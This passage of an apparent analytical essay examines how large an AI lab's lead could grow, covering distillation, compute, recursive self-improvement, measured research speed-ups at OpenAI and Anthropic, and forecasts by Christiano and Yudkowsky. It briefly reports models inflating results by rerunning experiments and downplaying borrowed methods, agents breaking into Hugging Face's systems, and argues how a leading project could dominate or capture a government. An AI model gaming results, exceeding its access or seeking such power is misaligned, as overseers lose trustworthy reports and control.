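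They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Lambert, answering the technology writer Ben Thompson in *How distillation is used today*, argued that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, although they preferred Fable for their own work. If Lambert is right, Moonshot nearly caught up with a leading model without copying it.

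He thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument. American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but they distil because it is cheaper.

Everyone in this dispute has an interest in it. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher have used distillation in their own work. Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute either, because scores alone can't separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by copying, as SCSP, an American policy group worried about distillation, concedes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). Distillation probably saves followers time and money, but the evidence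 doesn't show that they would stall without it.

### Computing power or private technique

A project that leads because of a secret method could lose its lead when the secret gets out. If it leads because it has more computing power, rivals have to buy chips to catch up, however much they learn.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to its training computation c:

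ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log(c) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect is progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", whatever makes one company's models consistently better than other companies' models with the same computation. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much computation raised the left-hand side of the equation by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50 to 69 percent.

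| Source of difference | Equivalent change in computation |
|---|---|
| Growth in training computation for the best models | About 5,000 times |
| Progress shared across the field | 7.5 times |
| Most efficient major developer compared with small developers | About 61 times |
| Efficient compared with inefficient models from one company (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 times |

Computation accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88 percent at the end. Private technique mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. These findings are consistent with followers being able to reach a level the leader passed some time ago with little computation, but struggling to match its newest model.

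The study's best early model was Meta's Llama 2 70B, so it must have left out GPT-4, which was already on sale and far stronger. The 5,000-fold growth therefore overstates how much the real frontier grew. The "secret sauce" also includes any benefit from training on a teacher model's output, so copying can look like private technique. Microsoft, for example, had the largest developer effect, and it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models.

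Even a published method may help rich companies more. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and found that together these had increased training efficiency less than tenfold. They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. Transformers needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

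Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they attributed 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with size. Their own networks had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it holds, a small laboratory can gain much less than a large one from the same published research.

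*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models. Companies short of chips might look for, and find, methods that suit them better.

### Whether diminishing returns save the followers

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that even an enormous advantage in computing power will eventually matter little. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. A standard scaling law then gives the difference in their models' error at predicting text after t years:

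gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The smaller developer's effective computation grows 3.92-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $340 million. By the twentieth it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year, so the later part of the curve can't be taken literally.

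A bigger problem is the assumption that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. All three authors also worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments suggest that the developer with more computing power benefits more.

The result also depends on measuring ability by prediction error, which can't fall below a fixed floor. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but may never close on an unlimited one. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. A leader with that much more computation might get 99 percent of steps right when a follower gets 98 percent. Those scores look nearly equal, but the leader's model can complete tasks about twice as long without anyone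 checking its work.

### What a leader can withhold

Restricting a model to selected customers keeps followers from training their own models on its outputs. If the company also keeps quiet about the results, outsiders learn later what is possible. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to release Fable 5. During such a delay, the leader can still use the withheld model to train its other models. More than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-weight models had not matched its hacking skills, as one would expect if restricted release slows followers. But the model was reportedly larger than its predecessors, so followers' lack of computing power may explain the lag just as well.

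A company can keep selling its model but hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this from the start, while Google showed users Gemini's reasoning at first and later hid it. In the experiments in *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but the summaries still helped. Followers can also ask for the reasoning in other ways. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out steps that could have led to finished answers.

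Anthropic also tries to detect and block suspicious accounts, but says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which could harm honest customers suspected by mistake. Export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Lambert thinks distillation will be far harder to stop than chip shipments. He also doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models, because selling access is a basic part of the business.

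The newsletter Interconnected predicts that restricting models like Mythos and Fable would set Chinese AI back only temporarily. It expects independent laboratories to suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

### Closeness that depends on the leader

A steady gap can hide how much a follower relies on copying. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a follower working alone would gain only 10. If copying also closes the gap at a yearly rate of half its current size, the gap will settle at 8 points, where copying recovers the 4 points a year that the follower would otherwise lose. A company that started 8 points behind and gained 14 points a year without copying would also stay 8 points behind. If the leader then made copying impossible, the copier would be 12 points behind after a year and 16 after two, while the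 self-reliant company would still be 8 behind.

These numbers are invented, but the measured gap between open-weight and closed models is ambiguous in the same way. Gradualists can't infer from that gap that powerful AI systems naturally have close rivals in other laboratories. Some of those rivals may be close because the leaders sold their best models, published their ideas or let their staff leave, all of which could change.

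However, no single company can cut the followers off completely. If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, the followers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models, or from one another's. Lambert says the best model to learn from is often a smaller, unexpected one. One company's withdrawal would matter most for abilities that only its model has.

The largest companies also depend much less on copying outputs. If Anthropic really reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in two weeks, it needed little more than the news that the method worked. So blocking distillation would be more likely to reduce the number of close rivals than to leave one company alone in front. To leave behind a rival with similar computing power, a leader would probably have to hide the breakthrough itself or buy far more chips.

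## How AI-run research would change a lead

A project could also pull ahead of its rivals by using its AI for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems improving the AI systems that do this research. A weak form already exists at the large AI companies, where AI writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments. A strong form could put one project far ahead, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next and how much rivals also benefit.

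### A chain reaction of improvements

People often compare recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. Suppose each improvement to an AI helps it find k further improvements on average. One improvement made by people then leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

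1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

This total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Raising k from 0.90 to 0.99 makes each improvement only 10% more productive but multiplies the total by ten.

The formula leaves out how long each generation takes. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was about 1.0006 and the output doubled roughly every two minutes. Each doubling took more than a thousand generations of neutrons. If a generation of AI improvements took a month, the pace of progress would take almost a century to double with the same k.

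Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so k will pass 0.5 and 0.9 before it reaches 1. While k is below 1, each chain of improvements dies out, but human researchers keep starting new ones. With k at 0.5, they would get twice as many improvements as they could make alone, so people should notice AI speeding up research well before AI can do the research without them.

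How much notice they get depends on how fast k rises. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 a month, and each round of improvements is quick. AI would make research twice as fast at the start, 5 times as fast after 30 months, 10 times after 40 and 100 times after 49. The world would have four years of warning, but when the leader's research became 100 times as fast, a rival three months behind would have a k of 0.96 and research only 25 times as fast. Christiano's reply therefore supports the precursor claim, but it doesn't show that a slightly weaker self-improver has nearly the same effect, or that a close follower stays close.

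The analogy to a nuclear chain reaction is also inexact, because a neutron splits at most one atom, while a better AI keeps helping with research until a still better one replaces it. It is therefore more natural to model the speed of progress as depending on the AI's current ability.

### Two projects, three months apart

Here, a project's ability means how much research its AI can do in a day. If two projects follow the same path three months apart, and ability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.41 times as capable as the follower, because 2^(3/6) ≈ 1.41.

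Now suppose that doubling an AI's ability makes progress four times as fast. Ability could then follow the curve 1/(24 − t), where t is the time in months. It doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then after another 3, and grows without limit as month 24 approaches. The follower is three months behind, so its ability is 1/(27 − t), and the leader is ahead by a factor of (27 − t)/(24 − t). In the table, ability is scaled so that the leader starts at 1.

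| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 23.5 | 48 | 6.9 | 7 |

The lead stays at three months, and neither project makes a jump. Yet in month 23 the follower's AI can do only a quarter as much research as the leader's. The leader had a system half as capable a month earlier, and many in between. The precursor claim is therefore true, but the rival claim, which was true at the start, is now false.

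The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is always 1 + (lead ÷ time left until month 24). The leader therefore becomes twice as capable as the follower when the time left equals the lead. A project with a one-year lead would reach that point in month 12, and a project with a one-week lead would reach it a week before month 24.

Leaks are one of several things that would break this model. If the follower learned enough from papers, departing staff and the leader's own products to cut its lag to one month, the ratio in month 23 would be 2 instead of 4. If it stole the leader's latest AI model, it would catch up at once, and with as many chips as the leader it could keep up.

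Limited computing power could also affect the lead. Suppose AI researchers ran short of chips for their experiments, so that each project's growth rate stopped rising once its ability reached 8. Ability would then double about every two months, and the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's would settle at about 2.7.

Diminishing returns could close the gap. If improvements became so hard to find that ability rose by only a fixed amount each month, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's would fall towards 1. If both projects faced the same ceiling, the follower would reach it three months after the leader, unless the leader used those months to stop the follower.

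### Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and takes six months to double the quality of its software, which lets it do research twice as fast. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes four and a half months, the third takes less than three and a half, and an endless series of doublings would fit into 24 months. If each requires three times as much, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen, so progress slows down.

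Davidson's simulation, which gave a median takeoff of about three years, includes both effects. Research spending improves chips and algorithms with diminishing returns, investors spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over a growing share of the research. Davidson expected that by the time AI could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on a cautious estimate and 1.8 on a bolder one. The effect grew from there, and automation shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

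He expected a much larger effect once AI could do all of the research. In a rough example, 20,000 people take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. By the time AI matches human researchers, a doubling might take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. But a tenth of the chips needed to train such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. If they could all work usefully at the same time, they would finish the doubling in a few weeks.

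Adding more AI researchers probably wouldn't speed up research proportionally. Some research has to happen in a fixed order, and a three-month training run can hold up any number of researchers. Davidson's model accounts for these limits with two settings: how much the remaining slow tasks delay the rest, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. With its cautious settings, the model no longer produces explosive growth.

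Davidson gave a 10 percent chance that the takeoff would last less than three months, a 25 percent chance of less than a year and an 80 percent chance of less than ten years, and he said these numbers were not robust. His model treats the field as a whole, so it can't show who would be ahead. But if the 10 percent figure is right, a project with a three-month lead would have about a one-in-ten chance of finishing its takeoff before the next project began.

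A rule from computing called *Amdahl's law* sets a simpler limit. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − a) times as fast. This has the same form as the chain-reaction formula, so the maximum speedup is 10 times when AI does 90 percent of the work and 100 times when it does 99 percent. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks that only people can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has already hit such a limit, because its AI, Claude, writes code faster than people can review it.

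Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall because present methods can't train judgement or because energy and chips run short. AI could do most of the work while people choose the direction, which Anthropic thinks is probably where things are heading. Or AI could design its own successors, and the pace would depend on computing power and how efficiently AI used it. Anthropic argues that even the second future brings compounding gains, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic sells the AI that would do this work, but it also says slowing down would probably be good if everyone could do it together.

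If computing power determines how fast research moves, AI-run research favours whoever owns the most chips, even if another project has the best model. Two companies with similar models and the same number of chips could run similar numbers of AI researchers, and a small laboratory with a brilliant idea would soon fall behind both.

Automation would also change how knowledge spreads. AI systems that do research don't leave for a competitor, and if they make most of the discoveries, fewer people may know the details. But a company that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it for their own research. If the company kept that model to itself, rivals would be left with an older one. Theft would also become more valuable, because a thief who took the model's weights would get the company's automated researchers as well as its product.

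### What AI can do in the laboratories now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

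A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covered somewhat shorter tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder jobs of writing code to run finished models.

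Raising the agent's success rate from 23 to 46 percent could more than double the time that delegating tasks to it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task if the agent has failed. At 23 percent success, delegating makes the work about 7 percent faster. At 46 percent it is about 42 percent faster, and at 79 percent it is 2.7 times as fast. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, so it could rise because they have learned which ones the agent fails at, or stay flat because they have started giving it harder ones.

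Agents do much worse when nobody has specified the method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with those of a recently published human method that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after correcting for how much its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing useful.

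Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and in their reports they played down how much they had borrowed from existing methods. People would have to check all such research, which removes part of the time saved. The published method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they couldn't fully match it either, so putting a known idea into practice was evidently hard too. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

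AI agents get much better research results where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

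Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. In April, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of them, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model of November 2025. On another set of moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic has since estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

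It is harder to tell how much faster all this makes a company. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's (2026) objections to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff included its small sample and the wording of its questions. METR also noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

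Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa has examined what the figure implies if work other than coding limits how much code people can use. If engineers once spent half their time on that other work, and a given amount of code still requires as much of it, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise means that the other work has sped up too or that people now write more code for each useful result.

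### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether its models were improving faster. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

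*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the chain-reaction formula, that corresponds to a k of roughly 0.4, well below the level at which the reaction could continue without people. The 1.7-fold speedup is also much less than the fourfold gain staff reported, as one would expect if computing power and human decisions hold back part of the work.

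These estimates are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But in a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals catch up faster.

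Rivals may also learn late how fast a leader is moving. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that a confidential version of the report put the speed-up only slightly below two and allowed that it might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

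If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it should have gained about 14 points on its rivals. But on 23 October its best released model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index. Either OpenAI had sped up about as much, or Anthropic's advantage was in models it hadn't released, or METR's estimate is too high. OpenAI's figures on its own agents make the first explanation believable. If it is correct, AI-run research has so far sped up both companies without putting either ahead.

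### How a lead becomes power

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is superior enough to dominate everyone else. To gain one, a leader has to turn its better AI into weapons, money or influence before its rivals catch up. In the two-project model, the takeoff lasts two years, but a three-month lead still leaves the follower far behind because most of the growth comes at the end. That lead looks small under Bostrom's test, which compares it with the length of the whole takeoff. If progress accelerates like this, a long takeoff gives less protection against a decisive strategic advantage than the test suggests.

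A leader can also use its lead to be more cautious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A project with a three-month lead could pause for that long and easily stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would lose first place.

Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead would have been enough to dominate the world in the industrial era, and he scaled this down to 0.3 to 3 years for a gradual AI takeoff. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project in such a takeoff would be able to dominate the world if it chose to. To compare military strength across time, he used chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the whole world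 of 1910, and noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

The usual objection was that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, while the rest of the world was speeding up too. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't need to, because every project can use all the public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others, even if together they discover far more. In the earlier example of a field that makes 1,000 improvements a year, the team that hid its 100 improvements was about six weeks ahead at the end of the year.

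He also gave reasons to think the leader could keep its discoveries secret. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't become 10 to 100 times faster. Investors had long tolerated losses at AI companies such as DeepMind, so a leader might not have to sell its discoveries to survive. The other projects could form an alliance, but he thought sharing AI research would be harder than agreeing on a trade embargo, and even a successful alliance would be just one more project that might win.

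In his example, leaks cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own assumption implies 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, which is towards the upper end of his range.

He withdrew the argument because of a different flaw. The same stock of secrets gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. If everyone in that field starts working ten times as fast, the others can match the 100 hidden improvements in four days instead of six weeks, so the leader has to keep adding secrets at the new pace to stay six weeks ahead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30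 years in the twentieth century.

This correction applies when projects share most of their progress. In the two-project model, they share none, so the lead stays at three months. AI-run research could make real projects more like those in the model if the leader's own AI made most of its discoveries and the leader published few of them. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

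Who the leader is matters too. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but thought this implausible for something as small as a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company needn't fight a government, because it might take one over from within by using its AI to make its lobbying and activism far more effective.

One of his readers pointed out that an advantage in software has to produce something outside software before it threatens anyone. If Germany's army of 1939 had arrived in 1910, its tanks and aircraft would already have been built, but a project with better AI would still need factories, and these might not speed up nearly as much as research. A lead of three months is very little time to build an army, but it could be enough for a project whose AI can break into its rivals' computers or win over the people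 who run a government.

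## What the two sides predicted and what happened

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours looking for near-term events they disagreed about. They gave firm, competing odds on only one, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They also made looser forecasts about money, products and the world economy, and five years later we can check many of them.

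### The Olympiad bet

In an exchange about computer theorem proving, Christiano said he thought an AI was well over five years away from winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Yudkowsky replied that he might not be surprised at all if it happened in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 percent, and the chance of a gold by the end of 2025 at under 4 percent. Yudkowsky put the latter at 16 percent or more, and the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8 percent.

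Christiano looked through past contests and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. In early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Math Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. His earlier estimate for gold had been under 4 percent, but he explained on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had made it before looking at any problems.

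On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same two exam sessions as human contestants, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

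Christiano was narrowly right about the hardest problem. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, when only five contestants did, though DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems. But Christiano's rules replaced problem 6 with problem 3 whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, presumably because algebra is easier for machines. That rule applied in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

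Christiano had calculated in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent. He also expected a gold to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where engineers put their effort than on steady scaling. He said the change would be smaller if AI won in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

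### Why the same result supports the rival claim

AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than Christiano expected, but his forecast was about the date, not about whether the leading project would have close rivals. Two companies reached gold at about the same time. There was also a clear precursor, since DeepMind had come within a point of gold in 2024.

The announcements came two days apart, which may make the companies look closer than they were. The Olympiad happens once a year, so a company ready in August 2024 and one ready in June 2025 would both have had their first chance at gold in the same week. Both models solved the same five problems, which is better evidence that the companies were close, though the sixth problem was very hard and could also have hidden a difference.

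Christiano had warned that the bet would reveal little about crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. But OpenAI used a general language model of the kind that all the leading companies were building, and Wei stressed that it wasn't a narrow method made for the task. The result would have fitted Yudkowsky's account of surprises better if it had come from a neglected branch of mathematics software.

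The bet also didn't cleanly test gradualism against fast takeoff. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons and guessed that most people in deep learning would go above 16 percent. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet. Some commenters on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* questioned how much creativity a gold requires, since strong contestants have read dozens of books of similar problems.

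After the IMO gold, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that METR's trend in task length had made it fairly likely. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. Three doublings in nine months would bring that to 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes contestants have per problem. But six of those nine months allowed for the delay before a company releases a model, and the calculation used a doubling time of three months instead of four because mathematics is easy to check. Without these adjustments, the method gives only about 34 minutes. A reader suspected "post facto wiggling". Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2021, that people can always find a trend line that leads to what happened.

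### Coding assistants and investment

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex was about a month old. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically within two and many programmers adopted it.

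Doubling $10 million every year from 2021 gives $160 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Codex and Claude Code are different products, but Christiano clearly expected much slower growth than the market for coding assistants has had. He was closer when he said it would be crazy for somebody to spend $1 billion on AI and then earn $100 billion a year from it. No company has done that, and the companies with large revenues have also had enormous costs.

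Christiano's forecast of very large investment has done better. In a conversation later that September, he and Yudkowsky discussed what evidence would favor each of their views with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who forecast AI progress. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single project passed $50 billion, people should begin to think the world looked a little like the one Christiano described. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own.

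In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. A year later Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its capital spending in 2026 would be at least $175 billion. Data centres serve customers as well as training new models, so these sums aren't quite what Yudkowsky meant. But they are so far above $50 billion that they still count as evidence for Christiano's view, though only weak evidence by Yudkowsky's own account.

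### Nvidia kept its lead

Christiano believed in 2021 that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at ten times their cost. He expected competitors to erode that markup and Nvidia's shares to underperform those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent, but he liked the bet even more for the next year. He offered to compare Nvidia with TSMC, which makes its chips.

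Nvidia was worth about $550 billion at the time and became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. Its value had grown about ninefold, while TSMC's had grown about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65 percent in the 2022 financial year to 75 percent in 2025, which means it went from charging nearly three times its production costs to charging four times.

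Nvidia's continued lead counts more heavily against the prediction of close rivals than the Olympiad result does. Christiano had explained the lead by saying that Nvidia hadn't sold many chips, so its lead hadn't been worth much and competitors had little reason to catch up. The market then became one of the most valuable in the world, and four years later Nvidia's margins were higher than before. Google and others were making competing chips, but they hadn't forced Nvidia to give up its profits. Large rewards attracted rivals but didn't bring them level with Nvidia, at least in a business where products take years to design and customers have built their software around the leader's chips.

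### Smaller forecasts for 2024

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to forecasting in November 2021. Yudkowsky asked about 2024, and Christiano gave quick guesses, warning that they would be easy to improve on.

| Christiano's guess for 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Live translation about as good as a skilled bilingual person typing at full speed | Roughly right for widely spoken languages |
| Google has a reasonably large lead in translation | Wrong: chatbots from several companies translated well |
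| One-in-three chance that Tesla has full self-driving | It didn't: drivers still had to supervise |
| Without that, 10 percent chance that Waymo serves about half of big US cities | It didn't: it served only a few |

Both men got something right about translation. Christiano expected good systems to come from training a large language model and then refining it on translated text, an approach he called boring. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 already understood language well enough that someone should be able to get excellent translation from it. He feared people might not notice this for a long time, but they noticed sooner. Yudkowsky gave no competing odds on any of Christiano's four guesses, so they show how well Christiano forecasts but give little evidence for one view over the other.

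The clearest concession came in the same conversation and concerned EfficientZero, the Atari program. Its improvement was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so the outsiders hadn't left it behind, and DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about learning from so little play. Christiano said his view had predicted such unexciting explanations more strongly than Yudkowsky's had. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and gave him "a Bayes point", meaning some credit for the better forecast.

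### World output is still on trend

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ended the world. He told Christiano and Cotra that output was the sum of so many things, and production had bottlenecks at so many stages, that a big jump in one area would barely change the total. World output is still growing at about 3 percent a year, much as it was when he said this.

Christiano's forecast hasn't failed. He predicted that a four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, and he thought a year of 10 percent growth before the end was very likely, but he didn't give a date for either. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with both views, although it is closer to what Yudkowsky emphasised.

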